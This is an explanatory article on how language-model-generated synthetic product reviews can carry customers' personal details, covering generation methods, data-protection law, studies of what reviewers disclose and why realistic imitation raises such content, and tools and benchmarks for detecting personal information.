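# Personal Details in Product Reviews Written by Language Models

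## Synthetic reviews and what counts as a privacy leak

A synthetic review is one that a large language model writes about a purchase or experience that never happened. It may praise a pair of boots or complain about a hotel room, and it usually reads much like a customer's review on a shopping site. Such reviews are one kind of synthetic data, which *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) describes as data that algorithms generate to mimic the characteristics of real data.

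Many people who make synthetic reviews want them as training material. A developer who builds software to tell praise from complaint needs thousands of labelled examples, and human labellers are slow and expensive. Nadăs and colleagues report that people needed about 1,000 minutes to label 3,000 sentences from a standard set of film review sentences, at a cost of $221 to $300. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produced 3,000 examples in about 46 minutes for $14.37. But a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on 3,000 examples labelled by people.

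Other makers of synthetic reviews want to protect privacy. A retailer may hold millions of reviews and private customer comments that outside researchers want to study. A synthetic set seems to offer a way to share what customers think in general without exposing what any one of them wrote. *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Review Generation with Diverse Writing Styles Using LLMs* (Atwal, Tieu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Santa Clara University and eBay, uses product reviews as its test case partly because reviewers reveal so much about themselves. Some sellers also use the same tools dishonestly, posting model-written praise for their own products as if it came from a customer.

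### Three ways to make a review

The simplest way to get a synthetic review is to prompt a language model for one. A prompt with no examples, such as a request for a positive review of a phone case, produces a usable but often bland result. Adding three to five real reviews to the prompt makes the output more realistic, though Nadăs and colleagues warn that the model may then repeat patterns from those few examples. The examples are the source data, meaning the real texts used to build a synthetic dataset. A prompt without examples has no source data, so any real person's details in the output must come from the model's original training or from chance.

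Rewriting ties synthetic reviews much more closely to real customers. The operator puts one real review into the prompt, asks for a new version, and repeats this for every review in the collection. Each synthetic review is therefore based on one real review, and the model can use any detail in it. The operator can remove names first, but a rewrite that changes every sentence may still include the reviewer's illness or her son's age.

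With fine-tuning, the operator trains a model further on a collection of real reviews, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles them. The model can then generate any number of new reviews with no real review in the prompt. Details from a customer's review can still appear in a synthetic one, but the link is hard to see because it depends on memorisation, in which a model stores particular training texts closely enough to reproduce them.

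*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers on auditing synthetic text, points out that the right method depends on what the data are for. Invented patient records in the correct format are enough to check that a database accepts them, but studying which treatments work requires synthetic records that keep the statistical patterns of the private ones. Similarly, a retailer that wants to know why tall customers return jeans needs a dataset that preserves the link between height and returns. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, explains in *Synthetic data* that imitating the real data more closely makes synthetic data more useful but also more likely to reveal someone's personal information. In an experiment on reviews described in a later section, prompts that demanded more realism produced more personal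 content.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a full name, email address or phone number, identifies one person by itself. Software finds many of these easily because they have a recognisable form.

An indirect identifier is a detail that many people share but that can single someone out in combination with others. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a street where several people wear black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. Reviews are full of such details. Atwal and colleagues quote an Amazon customer who bought an extra-large garment for an eleven-year-old who is 5'8" and weighs 110 pounds. The quoted sentence doesn't name the child, but very few children fit that description.

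A detail can identify someone without being about them. The EDPB gives the example of a device whose hardware number identifies its owner. In a review, a description of a child can identify the parent who wrote it, and details about the parent can identify the child.

### Four origins for one detail

A made-up review of a pair of jeans might read, "My daughter is six foot one and these are the first jeans that reach her ankles. No shop in Millbrook carries her length." The review contains no direct identifier, but it gives the daughter's height and names a town. If Millbrook is small, there may be only one young woman there who fits the description.

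If the retailer's source data include a review by a Millbrook mother and the generator copied her details, Amin and colleagues would call this a disclosure, by which they mean information that is rare in the source data and reappears in the synthetic data. The generator may copy a phone number, an unusual run of words, or the meaning of a whole record in new wording. The last is the hardest to find by searching. The disclosure could harm the mother, who never agreed to let the retailer pass her words to strangers, and the daughter, who wrote nothing and may not know the review exists. A neighbour who reads the synthetic data might recognise them both and learn whatever else was copied along with the height, such as a remark about the daughter's weight or health.

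The details could instead come from the model's original training. Developers train large models on web text, and the mother may once have written about her daughter on a forum. The retailer may never have sold the family anything, and a search of its records would find no match, but the review still exposes them. It adds little if the forum post is still online, but if the mother deleted the post, the review brings back something she had withdrawn.

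A match can also be a coincidence. The model has learned that reviews of long jeans tend to mention tall relatives, and Millbrook is a plausible name for a town. Across a few hundred thousand reviews, some of the combinations will fit real people. Amin and colleagues call a match that would have occurred without the person's data a phantom disclosure, and in their experiments phantoms made up more than a third of the apparent disclosures. They give the example of a generator that learns which area code is common in its source data and so produces the phone number of someone who isn't in that data. The term also covers details that the model recalls from its original training, because those too would have appeared without the retailer's data. A coincidental match doesn't leak the family's information, but a reader may believe it does and attribute to a real young woman opinions or illnesses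 she never had. The retailer may also spend time and money on a leak that did not happen.

Finally, the model may have invented the daughter in Millbrook, in which case the detail harms no one's privacy. It can still mislead shoppers if a seller posts the review as genuine, or an analyst who treats the height as a fact about customers.

The review has the same words in all these cases, so an investigator cannot tell which one applies by reading it. The investigator has to compare it with the source data and, ideally, with what the generator would have produced if that data had not included the mother's review.

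### Terms for measuring a leak

One tool researchers use for those comparisons is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together, so a computer can detect when two reviews tell the same story in different words. Atwal and colleagues compute a list for each word in a review and average them. Amin and colleagues use a Google model that turns each document into 768 numbers, then look for source records that are far from their nearest neighbours. Such a record has an unusual meaning, so a synthetic text very close to it is suspicious.

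In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the source data. The attacker might already have the mother's review and want to know whether the retailer used it. The answer reveals little that is sensitive when the product is jeans, but for reviews of a product that treats a medical condition, presence in the source data could itself reveal that the reviewer has the condition.

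Researchers often grade such an attack by its AUC ("area under the curve"). The attack scores many records, only some of which were in the source data. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen record from the source data scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because the AUC is an average over everyone, it can be near 0.5 even when the attack easily finds a few people's records.

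Differential privacy approaches the matter from the other end. It is a mathematical limit that the designer builds into the generator in advance, and it caps how much one person's data can change the output:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the generator, D is the source data, D′ is the same data with one person's records added or removed, and S is any set of possible outputs. Let S be every synthetic dataset that contains the Millbrook review. If the chance of getting one is one in a million without the mother's data, then at ε = 1 her data can raise it to at most about 2.7 in a million, because e is roughly 2.7. At ε = 10 the limit is about 2.2 in a hundred, which is a weak guarantee. A smaller ε therefore means stronger protection. Amin and colleagues observe that designers can choose values so large that the formal guarantee becomes meaningless, although many who run such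 systems, most famously the US Census, argue that they still have practical benefits. The formula also covers only the data in D, so applying it during fine-tuning does not protect data from the model's original training. Nor does it prevent coincidental matches with real people.

### What the law counts as personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means information that relates to an identified or identifiable natural person. British law uses essentially the same definition. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) splits the definition into two questions, whether the information relates to a person and whether someone can identify that person. If the answer to either is no, the information is anonymous and the regulation does not apply. For the second answer to be no, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it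 need not be zero.

If the model invented the daughter mentioned in a review, the detail is not personal data, because it relates to no real person. If the model copied her from a real review, the detail does relate to a real person, and the remaining question is whether that person can be identified. The answer can differ from one holder of the data to another, as the EU's Court of Justice said in a recent case, *EDPS v SRB*. The retailer can search its own records and find the mother. A university that receives only the synthetic file may be unable to do so, and the same file could then be personal data for the retailer and anonymous for the university. Anonymity is harder to achieve with product reviews than with hospital records because so many source reviews are public, and anyone with a search engine may be able to match an odd phrase to a username.

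The EDPB gives an example that closely parallels coincidental matches. A bank studies an anonymised dataset of old loans and concludes that a new applicant, who was never in it, is likely to default. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old dataset personal data about him. When it is unclear how an inference was reached, the board suggests producing the output once with the person's record in the original data and once without it. If the inference works equally well both times, it does not depend on that record. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. The board expressly includes synthetic data among the outputs from which someone might draw such inferences.

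A coincidental match could still fall within the definition later, however, because information can also relate to a person through its purpose or effect. If an employer took the jeans review to describe a real applicant and treated her differently because of it, the law might then cover the review. Details reproduced from the model's original training are even harder to classify. They are about a real person, yet removing her from the retailer's data would change nothing. Their classification depends largely on whether the "original dataset" in the board's test includes the text on which the developer first trained the model. The board defines that dataset as the information used to generate the output, which, read broadly, would include the training text.

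Under the EDPB's draft, if a dataset mixes personal and anonymous records and the holder does not handle them separately, the whole set counts as containing personal data, so one copied review can bring thousands of invented ones under the GDPR. The draft also describes an attacker who infers the salaries of a large workforce and gets one right with real confidence, but cannot tell which. The board does not treat that as identification. By analogy, a copied detail among thousands of invented ones may be safe from a stranger who cannot tell them apart. It is less safe from the neighbour in Millbrook, who knows the daughter and could recognise her.

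British guidance has become more cautious about synthetic data without banning it. A report from CPRD (2023), a service that supplies British patient records for research, presumed that output made from personal data remains personal unless someone can confidently demonstrate effective anonymisation. For the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, whether synthetic data is personal depends on whether the personal information behind it can be inferred. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote". The ICO published its anonymisation guidance in March 2025 and put it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act that June. In August 2026 it opened a consultation on further draft guidance for research. According to *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (Leiu,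 2026), the draft makes clear that synthetic data from personal sources is not automatically anonymous, and that the content of a text can identify someone even after names are removed.

The EU position is also unsettled. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB's text is a draft update to a 2014 opinion and was open for public comment until 30 October 2026. The definition of personal data that the draft relies on could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that national governments rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. Talks on the final text cannot start until the European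 Parliament has settled its own position.

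## What human reviewers reveal, and why imitation carries it over

People who review products tell strangers a lot about themselves, and a model that learns to imitate their reviews learns to include similar personal details. How many of these details appear in a synthetic review depends on what customers disclose and which details make a review seem genuine.

### What customers tell strangers

Atwal and colleagues ran tagging software over 2.5 million Amazon reviews to find names, places, numbers and references to people, and inspected the results. The sensitive details fell into five categories: personal names, family members, the body and health, clothing sizes and fit, and places. One review can include several. A customer writing about compression socks mentions plantar fasciitis (a painful heel condition), a shoe size, and a boyfriend who is getting the socks next. Another, praising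 a baseball cap, names the university the writer graduated from and mentions living in Hawaii for many years.

Long reviews tend to contain the most personal details, because their writers tell stories. But short reviews can contain them too. About 30% of the reviews in the collection have fewer than ten words. One of the shortest, "My granddaughter loves these!", mentions a family member and suggests that the writer is not young.

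The list shows what kinds of detail customers disclose. Atwal and colleagues based the categories on a look through what the software had tagged, and they don't report how many reviews fall into each. A count would have been hard to trust anyway, since the software often makes mistakes on short reviews.

*Applying Large Language Models to Sanitize Self-Disclosure in User-Generated Content* (Alfieri, Scoccia and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough figure for health details in reviews. The researchers searched 1,193 Amazon reviews of a turmeric supplement, each at least 30 words long, for keywords that often appear when customers discuss their health, and flagged 100 of them, or 8%. One customer wrote that a doctor had suggested the supplement, that the pain had eased, and that they now seldom took prescription medicine.

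The 8% could be too high or too low. A keyword search misses customers who describe an illness in unexpected words, and it can flag someone who only mentions an illness in passing. People who buy a supplement also have more reason to discuss their health than people who buy a lamp. The possible harm is clearer than the frequency. Alfieri and colleagues, who aimed to have ChatGPT rewrite such reviews without the health details, warn that people who disclose a health problem can lose insurance or a job as a result.

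Some clothing sites collect customers' body measurements along with their reviews. *Decomposing Fit Semantics for Product Size Recommendation in Metric Spaces* (Misra, Wan and McAuley, 2018) presents two datasets from such sites. One has 82,790 transactions from ModCloth, which sells women's vintage clothing, and the other has 192,544 from RentTheRunWay, which rents out clothes for special occasions. Both include customers' reviews, their measurements, and whether they reported each item as small, large or a good fit.

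McAuley's *Recommender Systems Datasets*, a page where researchers can download the data, shows a sample record from the rental site. The record gives a woman's age, height, weight, bust size and body type, the occasion for which she rented a romper, and the date of her review. In the review itself, she calls the romper adorable and wishes it had pockets, but she mentions none of her measurements. A developer would pass her measurements to the generator by using the whole record as source data, but not by using only the written reviews.

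### Why other shoppers want to know

Online shoppers can't try clothes on, and sizes vary widely between products. Misra and colleagues give the example of a medium jacket that one customer found slightly small, another just right, and a third slightly large. A shopper who knows each customer's height and usual size can guess whose experience will resemble her own. Better guesses help retailers too, by reducing returns. Software can also use these remarks. *Incorporating Customer Reviews in Size and Fit Recommendation systems for Fashion E-Commerce* (2022) argues that reviews may contain fit information that helps predict a customer's size better than product and customer records alone.

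The same reasoning applies beyond clothes. In *Characterizing and Identifying Socially Shared Self-Descriptions in Product Reviews*, Sun, Harper and colleagues (2023) studied what reviewers voluntarily say about themselves and found it a valuable guide to who will find a product helpful. If a reviewer of running shoes says that she has flat feet, other people with flat feet learn something they could not get from a star rating. Sellers can learn from these details too. Alfieri and colleagues cite a study in which Huang and others inferred customers' lifestyles from their Amazon reviews. These lifestyles predicted preferences better than the widely used "Big Five" personality traits did.

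Readers seem to reward reviewers who identify themselves. *Examining the Relationship Between Reviews and Sales* (Forman, Ghose and Wiesenfeld, 2008) analyzed Amazon data and found that community members rated reviews more positively when they contained information about the reviewer's identity. Products whose reviewers disclosed more also had higher sales afterwards, and the link was stronger when reviewers and buyers shared a location. This association doesn't prove that the disclosures caused the sales, but reviewers who want approval have a reason to disclose personal details, and so do sellers who fake reviews.

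Disclosure also varies with the setting. Forman and colleagues found that community norms influence whether reviewers disclose their identity, and Lee and Lee (2018) proposed in *Too Crowded to Disclose! Exploring the Relationship Between Online Crowdedness and Self-Disclosure* that how crowded a review page is also matters. A generator therefore has no single natural rate of personal detail to imitate. The rate for dresses on a rental site will differ from the rate for kitchen scales on Amazon.

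### What makes a review look genuine

People were adding personal touches to fake reviews well before language models could write convincing ones. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) compared 400 invented reviews of 20 Chicago hotels with 400 presumed honest reviews of the same hotels. Online workers wrote the invented reviews for a dollar each. They had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a fake review that sounded realistic and flattered the hotel. The presumed honest reviews were five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. The researchers excluded first-time reviewers, whose posts were more likely to be fake, and matched the two sets for length.

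They then trained software that told the two sets apart with 89.8% accuracy. The software gives each word or pair of words a weight, and the fifteen weighted most heavily as signs of an invented review included "i", "my", "husband" and "my husband". A second version, which counted only broad categories of words, also treated "i" and words about family as strong signs of invention. The word "we" pointed towards an honest review, as did concrete details of the hotel, such as "bathroom", "floor", "location" and "small".

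Part of the result surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that liars say "I" less often, as if to distance themselves from the lie. Ott and colleagues suggest that their writers were trying to seem credible by emphasising their own presence. One invented review, which opens with the writer and her husband arriving for their anniversary, makes the couple easy to picture but gives much less information about the room.

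The weights show which words helped the software, but not how often the words occurred, and the study covered only glowing reviews of popular hotels in one city. Some details in an invented review may also have been true, since a worker who had not stayed at the hotel may well have had a husband.

Readers did poorly at telling fake reviews from real ones. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and they tended to believe what they read. One student classed fewer than 12% of the reviews as fake, although half were.

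In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied how readers decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They trained language models to write personal profiles like those people post to find work, rent a room to travellers or meet a partner. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a model had written each profile. In the three main experiments they were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither a cash reward nor immediate feedback helped much.

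The participants nevertheless agreed with one another more often than chance would explain, so they must have shared some ideas about what human writing looks like. When they explained their judgements, many said that details of family and life experience suggested a human author. A statistical analysis confirmed that participants were more likely to believe a person had written a profile if it was in the first person or talked about family. But neither feature was significantly more common in the human profiles than in the generated ones. Readers therefore treat mentions of family as a sign of honesty, even though in the hotel reviews they suggested that the review was made up.

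Anyone who wants to deceive readers can exploit this mistake. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles participants would take for human, and used it to obtain generated profiles that were likely to pass. New participants judged these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary generated profiles and 51.7% for profiles by real people. The researchers remark that emphasising family topics doesn't take much machine intelligence. But the software used many features at once, so the gain can't be credited to family topics alone. People may also judge a dating profile differently from a product review.

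### Generated reviews that pass

For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues studied the style of real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, then used what they learned to write a long prompt for o1, an OpenAI model. They asked for a casual tone, uneven lengths and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They also asked for "elements of episodic memory or nostalgia", to suggest that the writer had really used the product.

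A sample of 288 British adults saw 25 real reviews and 25 generated ones, each with product information beside it, and labelled each review real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time. They labelled 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the generated ones as real.

Seven language models took the same test three times each and scored between 35.6% and 50%. They labelled reviews as real even more often than the human participants did. On average they recognised only 9% of the generated reviews, compared with 36% for the humans, and one model labelled every review as real. All seven ranked among the ten best on a public leaderboard in March 2025, but newer models have since replaced them, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

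*Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* also found that people were unreliable at recognising generated text, this time in Japanese, and readers again mistook o1's writing for a person's. But Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, describe the evidence on generated reviews as mixed. Some studies find, for instance, that generated reviews are easier to read but less specific and less emotional, though these differences may not hold for other sites or newer models.

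None of this research measured how much private information the generated reviews contained, but Meng and colleagues counted first-person pronouns, which are a rough sign of personal writing. The real reviews averaged 1.4 and the generated ones 2.6, but the generated reviews were also nearly twice as long, at 66 words against 36. Both sets therefore had about four first-person pronouns per hundred words. With only 25 reviews in each set, and a few very long ones among them, the differences in pronoun count and length were not statistically significant.

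### Why a faithful imitation mentions children

Realistic synthetic reviews must contain personal details about as often as real reviews do. If 10% of a product's real reviews mention a child, and a generator's output matches those reviews in every respect, then about 100 of every 1,000 synthetic reviews will mention a child. The exact number will vary by chance, usually between about 80 and 120.

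No generator matches perfectly, but the argument also works for one that comes close. Statisticians measure the difference between two sources of text by their total variation distance, δ. To find it, one considers every possible set of reviews, such as "all reviews that mention a child" or "all reviews under ten words", and compares how often each source produces a review from that set. The largest gap is δ. If g is the fraction of synthetic reviews that mention a child, it follows that

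|g − q| ≤ δ

If q is 10% and δ is 0.02, g must be between 8% and 12%. A generator that never mentions a child has a δ of at least 0.10, however good its reviews are otherwise.

Someone trying to detect synthetic reviews could use that omission. Given an equal mixture of real and synthetic reviews, she could label a review real if it mentions a child and synthetic if it doesn't. She would be right about all the synthetic reviews and a tenth of the real ones, or 55% overall. That is only slightly better than guessing, but better than people did in the experiment by Meng and colleagues. The same test works for any detail that real customers mention and the generator avoids, including husbands, bad knees and shoe sizes. An operator who wants the synthetic reviews to pass every such test has to let the generator include all these details.

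However, the argument depends on what "realistic" means. Reviews can fool people without matching real ones, because people look for the wrong things. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group of readers mark profiles that were nonsensical or repetitive. A simple rule based on those marks identified the source of a profile 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who tried to identify it directly, so the profiles differed even though participants couldn't tell them apart.

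Generated reviews also differ from real ones when nobody pushes the model to match them. *MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024) compared 10,000 real hotel reviews in ten languages with 10,000 that GPT-4 had written after seeing real examples. In English, the generated reviews were somewhat longer on average, at 56 words against 49, but their lengths varied only about half as much, with fewer very short or very long reviews. The generated English reviews also named cities more often. The prompt had told the model which city the hotel was in, so it could name the city without copying a customer's disclosure of location.

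If a plain prompt produces bland reviews with few personal details, g starts below q. As the operator demands more realism, g should rise towards q. Imitation alone is enough to explain this pattern, without any copying.

### How the rate can overshoot

Length is one reason why g might rise above q. Suppose that 80% of real reviews are short and 6% of those mention a child, while the other 20% are long and 26% of those do. The overall rate is 10%:

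0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 26% = 10%

Now suppose that a generator writes short reviews just like the real short ones and long reviews just like the real long ones, but makes half of its reviews long. Its rate is

0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 26% = 16%

Nobody asked for more children. The generator simply wrote more reviews of the kind that has room for them.

Operators may favour long reviews without meaning to, especially if they use a language model to judge the results. In tests by Meng and colleagues, the models were much better at recognising real reviews when these were long (a correlation of 0.85) and worse at recognising generated reviews when these were long (−0.47), which suggests that they treated length as a sign of authenticity. An operator who kept only the reviews that such a judge accepted would end up with longer reviews, and probably more personal ones.

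Making text more realistic can mean shortening it, though. In *A moral Turing test*, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to make another model's answers to moral questions seem more human. It shortened them, added typing errors and imitated human examples, and readers then found it harder to tell that a model had written them. An operator whose reviews were too long might shorten them too, which would reduce the number of personal details.

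Selection by human readers could also push g above q. Suppose q is 10%, and 100 of 1,000 candidate reviews mention a child. If readers accept 65% of those as genuine but only 50% of the other 900, and the operator discards the rest, 65 reviews that mention a child survive, along with 450 that don't. The rate among the survivors is 65 out of 515, or 12.6%. If the operator fine-tunes the generator on the survivors and repeats the process twice more, with readers who keep the same preference, the rate reaches nearly 20%, while real customers still mention children in 10% of their reviews.

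The percentages in this example are invented, but the preference has some support. Participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues favoured family topics, and profiles selected by software that had learned their preferences seemed more human than profiles written by people. The researchers don't report how much the amount of family content changed. It is also unclear how strong the preference would be for reviews. Meng and colleagues found that their participants were suspicious of very positive reviews, so a grandmother's glowing review might lose as much credibility for its praise as it gained by mentioning her grandson.

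A prompt can have the same effect more directly. Meng and colleagues found that detailed stories were fairly rare in real reviews, since only 12.5% used more than five past-tense verbs. They then asked the generator to include memories and nostalgia, but they also asked for a mixture of brief and detailed reviews, so the request may not have led to too many stories. But an operator who notices a feature that makes some reviews convincing and asks for it in every review will get more of it than real customers supply.

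### Personal language without real people

The argument so far implies that generated reviews will mention more personal details, such as a daughter or a bad knee. Those details need not describe real people, because a model can match the rate at which human reviewers mention them without copying any particular reviewer.

A generator could write ordinary comments about a product and, one time in ten, add a child with a made-up name and age. Its rate would be exactly q, and it would disclose nothing about any customer. A machine that reprinted the real reviews unchanged would also have a rate of exactly q, but every child in its output would be real. Counting the reviews that mention children doesn't distinguish between the two. By that count, a generator that mentions a child in only 1% of its reviews, but copies each one from a customer, would even look safer than the generator that invents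 them.

The strength of this conclusion depends on how much detail the generator has to match. Many customers mention a daughter, so a generator can learn how common daughters are without relying on any one family. But suppose a file of a million real reviews contains exactly one that mentions a daughter who is six foot one and lives in Millbrook. A generator that matched the file on every combination of details, however rare, would have to produce that combination about once in a million reviews. In the extreme case, a perfect match to the file is a copy of it. This helps explain the ICO's warning that closer imitation makes synthetic data more revealing.

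A shopper who reads about a tall girl in Millbrook can judge whether she is plausible, but can't check whether she appears in the retailer's files. An invented girl will do as well as a real one, so optimising a generator only for readers' judgements doesn't particularly favour copying. Fine-tuning does favour it, because it adjusts the model to make the words of the source reviews more probable. A model that has memorised an unusual review does better at that task than one that has learned only what such reviews are usually like.

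More personal language can still come with more disclosure if the generator copies some of its details. Let c be the fraction of the children in the synthetic reviews whom the generator copied from the source data. Then N synthetic reviews, with at most one child in each, contain about

N × g × c

copied children. If c is zero, raising g from 10% to 16% adds 60 children to every 1,000 reviews and discloses none of them. If c is 1%, the number of copied children rises from 1 to 1.6 per 1,000. The prompt that raises g might also change c in either direction, for instance by leading the model to lean more heavily on the examples it has seen, or to invent more freely.

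Even if the generator invented all the extra children, they also make coincidental matches more likely. Anyone with the synthetic reviews can estimate g by counting, but estimating c requires information beyond those reviews.

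## Detecting and counting personal details in a generated dataset

One person can mark every mention of a daughter, a bad knee or a home town in a few dozen synthetic reviews, but for a hundred thousand the operator needs software. How well the software works depends on the kind of detail. Email addresses are easy to find because they always have the same form, but a review might refer to a child as "my eldest", "our little one" or "my 11yo", and no simple search finds all three.

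Researchers usually test a detector on texts in which someone has already marked the details. Recall is the fraction of the marked details that the detector finds, and precision is the fraction of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that finds half of the details, and is right in four flags out of five, scores 0.62.

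### Patterns for fixed forms

The simplest detector is a hand-written pattern. For an email address, the pattern is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, note that this form is often sufficient evidence by itself. (PII stands for "personally identifiable information", the field's usual term for personal details.) A string of digits is harder to classify because it could be a bank account, an order number or a part number, so rule-based systems also look for a nearby word such as "bank". *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes such systems as highly precise on emails and phone numbers but weaker on names and loosely written addresses.

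Atwal and colleagues found five categories of sensitive detail in Amazon reviews, and emails and phone numbers are not among them. Text patterns can catch some of the details in those categories. A pattern for heights might match 5'8, 5 ft 8 and 173 cm, but it would miss "six foot one". The weight in "5'8 and 110" has no unit, so the number could as easily be a price.

Ready-made detectors often have no label for a given type of sensitive detail. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four common detectors, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, on 1,773 scanned documents in which annotators had marked eleven types of sensitive detail. Seven of those types were not supported by any of the detectors. All four found every age, but their recall on US Social Security numbers ranged from 70% to 97%. If a tool like these flags nothing in a set of synthetic reviews, the reviews may still be full of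 details that it isn't designed to detect.

### Tagging names and places

A named-entity tagger labels the names, places, organisations, dates and numbers in a text. spaCy, a free language-processing library, includes a widely used one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that this tagger learns from labelled text to classify each word using the words on both sides. Microsoft's Presidio, which is also free, combines spaCy's tagger with a set of patterns, so it can look for both names and phone numbers.

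Atwal and colleagues used spaCy's small English model, which labelled "thirteen-year-old" as a date, and "160 lbs" and "5 ft 8" as plain numbers. The model picks up some details about people's bodies, but it gives them the same labels as delivery dates and pack sizes. It gives "granddaughter" no label, because the word isn't a name.

The tagger also makes many mistakes on short reviews. The researchers inspected 1,000 real reviews in which it had labelled an unusually large share of the words as named entities, and only 10–20% contained a sensitive term. Most of the rest were false alarms caused by capital letters. In "Cheaply made", for example, the tagger had so few neighbouring words to use that it relied on the capital and labelled "Cheaply" as an organisation. These reviews were an extreme group, so the error rate across all reviews is probably lower.

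Such errors could distort a comparison between real and synthetic reviews. Many customers write only a short phrase like "Super Cute!" If a language model writes full sentences with ordinary capitals, the tagger will make fewer mistakes on its output, and the real reviews will seem to contain more names and places, relative to the synthetic ones, than they do.

### Word lists

A list of kinship terms finds words like "granddaughter" that the tagger misses. Lists take little effort to use, and anyone can check why a review was flagged. But a list also wrongly flags "boyfriend jeans" and "mom jeans", which are clothing styles. It misses the customer who bought a garment for "my 11yo", because that phrase contains no kinship term. Adding terms to the list finds more relatives but also produces more false matches.

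*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used patterns to extract statements that people had made about themselves in online comments. It then checked 100 comments from each of four groups by hand and rejected 11 about relationships, 9 about demographics, 17 about attitudes and 25 about experiences. The check covered only comments that the patterns had found, so these error rates don't include disclosures that the patterns missed.

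Searching for "I", "my" and "we" is much less precise. In *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, Jangra, De and colleagues at the University of Surrey used a list of first-person words to narrow down a collection of Reddit posts, then had annotators read 3,264 of those that remained. Only 1,183 (36%) revealed any of the kinds of personal detail the researchers were looking for.

### Trained span detectors

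A span detector marks the exact stretch of text that reveals a personal detail and labels the kind of detail. Developers train it on examples labelled by people or other models, so it can identify "my 11yo" as a reference to a child without needing that phrase on a list.

The Surrey annotators used 19 categories, which cover much more of what reviewers disclose than most tools do:

- **Identity:** name, birth date, age, gender, gender and age together (as in "21M"), ethnicity, religion and sexuality
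- **Place:** location and country
- **Family and relationships:** marital status, relationship, parenthood and family
- **Body and health:** physical appearance, medical information and mental health
- **Work and education:** employment, and degree or designation

A post that mentions the writer's son falls under parenthood, and one that gives a height and weight falls under physical appearance. Clothing size has no category of its own.

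The researchers had three language models rewrite the revealing posts with different personal details, and annotators marked the details in the rewritten posts. A detector trained on these synthetic posts scored an F1 of 0.70, where a span counted as found if at least half of it overlapped. The task is hard for people too, since two annotators' marks on the original posts had an F1 of 0.83 even when any overlap counted.

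The detector may do worse on product reviews than it did in tests by Jangra and colleagues, who used synthetic posts like those it had learned from. Each original post could have up to three rewritten versions, so the training set may have included other versions of some test posts. The originals came from active members of a forum for LGBT people. Of the 2,956 details that annotators marked in them, more than a third concerned gender or sexuality, and only 44 concerned physical appearance. A developer who wanted to find heights and weights in clothing reviews would need many more examples of those.

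Counting by category is still useful, because a total doesn't show changes in the mix of details. The posts that Llama 2 rewrote had roughly the same proportions of each category as the originals. The posts that the newer Llama 3 rewrote had fewer details about gender, sexuality and family, and more about age.

Several newer detectors are free to download. One is Privacy Filter, which was released in April 2026 and is small enough to run on a laptop (OpenAI, 2026). It has eight labels: account numbers, addresses, emails, names, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, and secrets such as passwords. None covers family, health or the body. OpenAI explains that the model is trained to prioritise personal identifiers and often doesn't remove context that isn't strongly linked to a person. That may suit a company cleaning its logs, but in a review, context often identifies someone. Operators can train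 the model further on their own labels.

*GLiNER2-PII* (2026) presents another open detector that recognizes 42 types of personal detail. The detector belongs to the GLiNER family of models, which can search for categories the user names. An operator could ask for "family member" or "clothing size" without retraining the model, but would need to check its accuracy on such labels.

### What the benchmarks show

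Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison of detectors in *REDACT*. They built a test collection of 13,427 generated texts in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal detail, and ran five detectors on 1,000 of the texts. They also measured recall on highly sensitive details, including illnesses, allergies, religion and dates of birth.

| Detector | Method | F1, all details | Recall, highly sensitive details |
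|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a tagger | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Trained span detector | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained span detector | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted language model | 0.636 | 0.77 |

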